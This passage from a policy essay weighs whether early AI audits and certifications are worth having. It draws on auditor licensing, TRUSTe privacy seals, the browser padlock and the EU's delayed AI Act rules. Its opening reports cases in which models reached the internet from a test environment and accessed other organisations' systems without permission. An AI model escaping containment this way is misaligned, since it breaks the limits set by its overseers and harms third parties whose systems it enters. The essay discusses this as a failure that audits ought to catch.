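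It matters which type of audit the accord covers. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor who examined only the model might miss this kind of failure, because it also depends on how engineers connected the test environment to the internet. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the whole system. They found audits presented as system assessments that reported only the model's accuracy.

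Bills in Congress would handle auditors' qualifications differently. The bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have the federal government license private verifiers. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito reintroduced in 2025, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for assessing AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that assess them. That approach would leave more room for methods to change, but developers could ignore the guidelines.

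A licence would help to exclude incompetent or conflicted auditors, but buyers could also read too much into it. If the accepted methods find 40% of faults, a qualified auditor may still miss the other 60%. A better licence would require candidates to find faults that examiners had planted, as in *AuditBench*. Suppose candidates had to find at least 8 of 10. A candidate with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, while one with a 58% chance, the average for the best tool in *AuditBench*, would pass about 14% of the time. If the weaker candidate could take five such exams, they would have a 52% chance of passing at least one, so the licensing body would need to limit or count attempts.

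### Whether officials stood down

Critics of early audits fear that officials will stop scrutinising companies that have had one. The reaction to the accord looks at first like an example. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

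But nobody had carried out an audit under the accord when Sacks said this, so no audit result can have reassured him. Trump had also resisted new AI safety rules before the signing, so the accord may have given officials a convenient reason for a policy they already preferred. Even then, it could have prevented regulation by making inaction easier to defend, but that would be hard to prove. The government has since gone back to the companies and obtained deadlines, so they are under slightly more supervision than they were in September.

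A clearer case comes from aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that found Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An international panel concluded in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about the new flight-control software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The next month, the FAA took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX.

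The FAA left checks to someone else, in an industry with some of the most mature safety methods anywhere. False confidence was probably not the only reason, since the agency also had limited staff and Congress had encouraged it to delegate. In the case of the AI accord, the government was not already inspecting the companies the way the FAA inspects aircraft makers, so there is less official checking for an audit to replace. The greater risk is that Congress will put off creating official checks.

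Evidence that audits give officials false confidence, as critics fear, would have to come from what officials do after the first audits. Critics would have a strong case if legislators cited a favourable report when dropping a bill, or if a regulator closed an inquiry because a company had an auditor. Their fear would look exaggerated if officials asked for the full reports and questioned companies about the findings. So far this fear is mostly a prediction, except in court, where at least one judge has counted compliance with a weak standard in favour of the evidence.

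### Records, access and duties

Defenders of audits can reply that even weak ones help outsiders scrutinise companies. The comptroller could criticise New York City's enforcement, and Wright and colleagues could count the missing reports, because Local Law 144 specified what employers had to publish. Without the law, both would have had to ask employers for information that the employers had no duty to provide.

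An audit can also create evidence against the organisation that paid for it. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 gives a rejected applicant a starting point for a lawsuit. Under the accord, board members who have received an auditor's warning about a problem will find it harder to claim later that they did not know about it. An audit can have these effects even if it misses most faults, because one serious written finding may be enough to make a company act.

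Auditors may also gain access that nobody outside the company had before. Many of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed depended on what the developer was willing to share, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers. In medical devices, by contrast, an international audit programme gives participating regulators full access to the systems they audit. AI companies that get used to admitting auditors may later find it harder to refuse a regulator.

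This reply is strong when people outside the company can see the results. It is weaker for DNA software, since most laboratories have not put their reports in the public repository. It is weaker still for the accord, under which auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. A customer might learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditor found. Desai wants the reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly enough for customers and regulators to use. A company could publish that much without revealing how to evade its monitoring.

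## Do weak schemes improve once they are in use?

Buyers may be right to accept weak audits for a few years, including those the AI companies promised in the White House accord, if the audits improve with use. Otherwise, waiting looks wiser. Among older schemes, privacy seals for websites stayed weak for more than a decade, and Google removed the padlock from its browser's address bar because so many people misread it. The EU does not yet know what its rules for high-risk AI will achieve because it postponed them in July 2026, days before most were due to apply.

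### Web privacy seals

In the late 1990s, a group of respected companies backed TRUSTe, an organisation that let websites display a seal if they met its privacy rules. The companies hoped that private certification would spare them from regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy. Critics of AI audits fear that audits will displace regulation in the same way.

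At Harvard Business School, Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He took about half a million of the most popular websites and looked up each one in the records of SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave a new email address to every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.)

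| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. Sites with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simpler sites can, so he also compared only those with forms and downloads. The association was then about half as strong, but still statistically significant.

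Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, a form of Akerlof's lemons problem. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes its money from spam can gain much more. If the certifier's check is easy to pass, the worst sites have the strongest reason to apply.

Adverse selection can make even a useful test misleading. In the earlier example of 100 products, 20 of them faulty, every maker submitted its product. Suppose instead that makers submit all 20 faulty products but only 30 of the 80 sound ones.

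| Share of faults the test finds | Share of certified products that are faulty | Share of uncertified products that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | 14% |
| 58% | 22% | 19% |
| 95% | 3% | 28% |

A seal is a good sign only if a larger share of sound products than of faulty ones carry it. In this example, 37.5% of the sound products carry it, so the test has to find more than 62.5% of the faults before a buyer should prefer a certified product. The best tool in *AuditBench* averages 58%, which would fall just short. TRUSTe's seal failed the same condition, since about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites carried it, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

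In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site had to change something before receiving the seal. The failure rate does little to support TRUSTe's case because it does not show how many bad sites passed. The required changes are a better argument, since certification may have improved each site a little even though certified sites were worse on average. Edelman's comparison cannot rule this out.

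SiteAdvisor also measured things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply with those rules. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of general good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's tests were closer to what they cared about. His study is therefore good evidence of false confidence but weaker evidence that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. To show misapplication, he cites Gratis Internet, which TRUSTe investigated in 2004 after complaints. TRUSTe found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

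Edelman also used old membership lists to see whether the seal improved over time. Among all members, not only the popular sites, the share that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. If some of the bad early members had closed before the tests, the early lists would look better than they were. The trend is therefore uncertain, but it does not support the idea that TRUSTe improved with practice.

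Hundreds of companies kept renewing TRUSTe's seal, although in theory customers should learn to ignore a bad seal and companies should then stop paying for it. A company can easily measure a seal's value by showing it to only some visitors, so the renewals suggest that customers still responded to it. Edelman thinks some users were slow to learn and kept trusting the seal because respectable companies had carried it first.

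TRUSTe had little reason to become stricter, because the companies it certified each paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and required no member to change anything as a result. BBBOnLine examined applicants more carefully, and its certified sites did at least as well as the average, though with only three bad sites the difference could be due to chance. But it was slow, issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants, losing to a laxer certifier as Akerlof's argument predicts.

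In November 2014, fifteen years after endorsing such seals, the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but between 2006 and January 2013 it failed to do so more than 1,000 times. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

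PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports TRUSTe's defence that it had missed less than 10% of its scheduled checks. TRUSTe said it had checked most of the companies concerned every other year because they had two-year contracts. If so, most certified companies did get their annual check, and the more serious problem was how little the checks found. The FTC's case did not address that. The payment was less than $200 per missed check, which was small compared with the fees.

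### The browser padlock

The padlock in a browser's address bar was a much more accurate sign. It meant that the connection to a website used HTTPS, which encrypts data so that nobody can read or alter it in transit. It did not show that the people running the site were honest. A fraudster who builds a fake bank site can also use HTTPS, so the padlock could appear on a page that sent victims' passwords to the fraudster.

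*It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about what the browser's padlock meant. Respondents could tick several answers, and only 11% ticked a secure connection alone. Another 59% expected a secure connection and other protections, such as respect for their privacy. The remaining 30% did not expect a secure connection but believed the padlock offered something else.

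The researchers also showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, with the icon chosen at random. Of those who saw a padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 53% of those who saw a neutral "tune" icon, which looks like a pair of sliders, and 50% of those who saw no icon. The shop was otherwise the same, so the padlock raised people's stated willingness to buy by more than 20 percentage points. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

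People probably pay less attention to the icon when they are actually shopping, as von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier experiment they cite, every participant entered a banking password even though the padlock was missing. But in another, people were more likely to enter passwords on fake sites that displayed signs of HTTPS, so misreading the icon can do harm.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* warned in 2019 that criminals were relying on the public's trust in the browser padlock, which security training had told people to look for. In the same year, Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* noted that HTTPS had been expensive for criminals when certificates cost money, but that several services now gave them away. The padlock may once have been weak evidence of honesty because few fraudsters paid for it.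 An AI certificate could likewise lose its value as evidence if assessments become cheap enough for everybody to buy one.

Google first tried redesigning the padlock in 2016, but this did not work. Google also announced in Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) that Chrome would start to mark some unencrypted pages as "non-secure", beginning with those that asked for passwords or credit cards. Warnings can create false confidence in whatever carries no warning. That risk is small here because a browser checks every page and can tell whether the connection is encrypted.

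In May 2023, Google announced that it would replace Chrome's padlock with the tune icon that September. The main reasons, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), were that people still misunderstood the padlock and that it no longer distinguished one site from another. Only 14% of the top million websites supported HTTPS in 2013, but by 2023 more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, users opened the site's security information and settings more often and did not seem confused.

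The padlock's history partly supports starting early. Encryption spread from a small minority of sites to almost all of them while the padlock was in use, although the warnings and free certificates probably helped too. Google also measured how people misunderstood the padlock and acted on it. But the misleading sign survived for 21 years after researchers pointed out, in 2002, that a padlock suggests a secure place more than a secure connection.

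Withdrawing the padlock also made some people wary of a legitimate shop. In the survey, about a quarter of those who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing, and few of them would have gone on with their order. Most were reassured by a panel explaining that the connection was secure. If a government withdrew a familiar AI certificate, it might likewise have to explain to buyers that the products had not become worse.

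### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants, including requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The technical standards that were supposed to explain to companies how to meet these requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the requirements.

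| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. Its stated reason is that, without standards, guidance and authorities, the rules would have been hard to apply and compliance costs would have risen too much. According to Euronews (2025), CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay when the European Commission proposed it. The consumer organisation BEUC called the wider proposal deregulation that would benefit big technology companies almost exclusively.

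Civil society groups objected to the change. In an open letter, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, complained that it left people without "adequate and timely protection" and that the Commission had not assessed its impact. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds that companies and public bodies already use AI in workplaces, health care, policing and migration, so harmful systems can stay in use for longer without the safeguards.

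The delay may leave some people unprotected for longer than the dates suggest, because a system already on sale when the rules start to apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling new copies of the same design without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to put off major improvements.

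Those who favoured the delay can reasonably answer that, if the rules had applied in August 2026, companies would have declared compliance with requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. They would have assessed themselves for most of the sensitive uses, since the AI Act brings in outside assessors mainly for biometric systems such as face recognition. A hospital or an employer could easily have mistaken such a declaration for proof of accuracy. The Act's bans on certain practices have also applied since February 2025, so people already have some protection.

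This answer is a better reason to postpone the declarations than to postpone everything else. A company can record its hiring tool's failures before anyone has agreed how accurate such a tool must be, and those records would help the people writing the standards. The EU postponed documentation and monitoring along with everything else. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the EU's public register of high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027. Much of what regulators could have learned during the delay may therefore go unrecorded.

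The Commission originally wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so slow committees cannot postpone the rules indefinitely, but the standards may still not be ready in time. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between a second delay and declarations that mean little. It is too early to tell whether waiting has produced better methods. The standards should give some indication once they are published, especially if they require evidence of how many faults a test finds.

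### Conditions for improvement

These histories suggest that use alone does not improve a scheme. At a minimum, someone has to see the failures and be able to connect them to the products that passed. American cancer registries made this possible for mammography software. TRUSTe's failures became visible only because SiteAdvisor had tested the same websites for its own purposes.

Public evidence of failures was not enough to make TRUSTe improve. Edelman's results were public by 2006, and the missed checks continued until 2013. Whether the certifier loses something when it is wrong probably matters too. TRUSTe earned fees only from the sites it approved, and its terms told users not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, or at least publishing the complaints about the sites they certify.

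However, the evidence is mixed on whether certifiers need to face a legal or financial penalty. BBBOnLine disclaimed liability and charged similar fees to TRUSTe, yet it was more careful. Edelman thinks that its parent organisation's long tradition of self-regulation protected it from the temptation to approve everyone. Fear of losing a good reputation may keep a certifier careful even without a penalty, but TRUSTe's initial good reputation seems mainly to have made its seal more useful to bad sites.

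Requirements also have to rise as products improve, as Euro NCAP's did for cars. Otherwise the sign stops separating good products from bad ones, as happened with the browser padlock. New York City's hiring law cannot improve this way as it stands, because it sets no minimum result for the city to raise. An AI scheme could require assessors to find half of a set of planted faults at first, and a larger share each year.

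Finally, someone needs both the power to withdraw a sign that misleads people and a reason to use it. Google could remove the padlock with a software update, and it earned no fee for displaying one. TRUSTe could revoke a certificate at any time, but it lost a customer whenever it did. A government could keep this power by giving an AI certificate an expiry date, so that it lapses unless officials find evidence that it works. It is easier still to defer a certificate before anyone has one, as the EU in effect did. This fits Collingridge's point that changes are easier to make early, but deferral leaves no certificate in use to learn from.

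These cases are not a random sample. Researchers study a scheme because it failed badly or succeeded visibly, so schemes that improved quietly or collapsed before anyone noticed are less likely to be studied. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the different conditions. Euro NCAP both raised its requirements and had injury records to check them against, so we cannot tell from its success which mattered more. A fairer test would take all the certification schemes that started in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and track how each one's detection rate changed.
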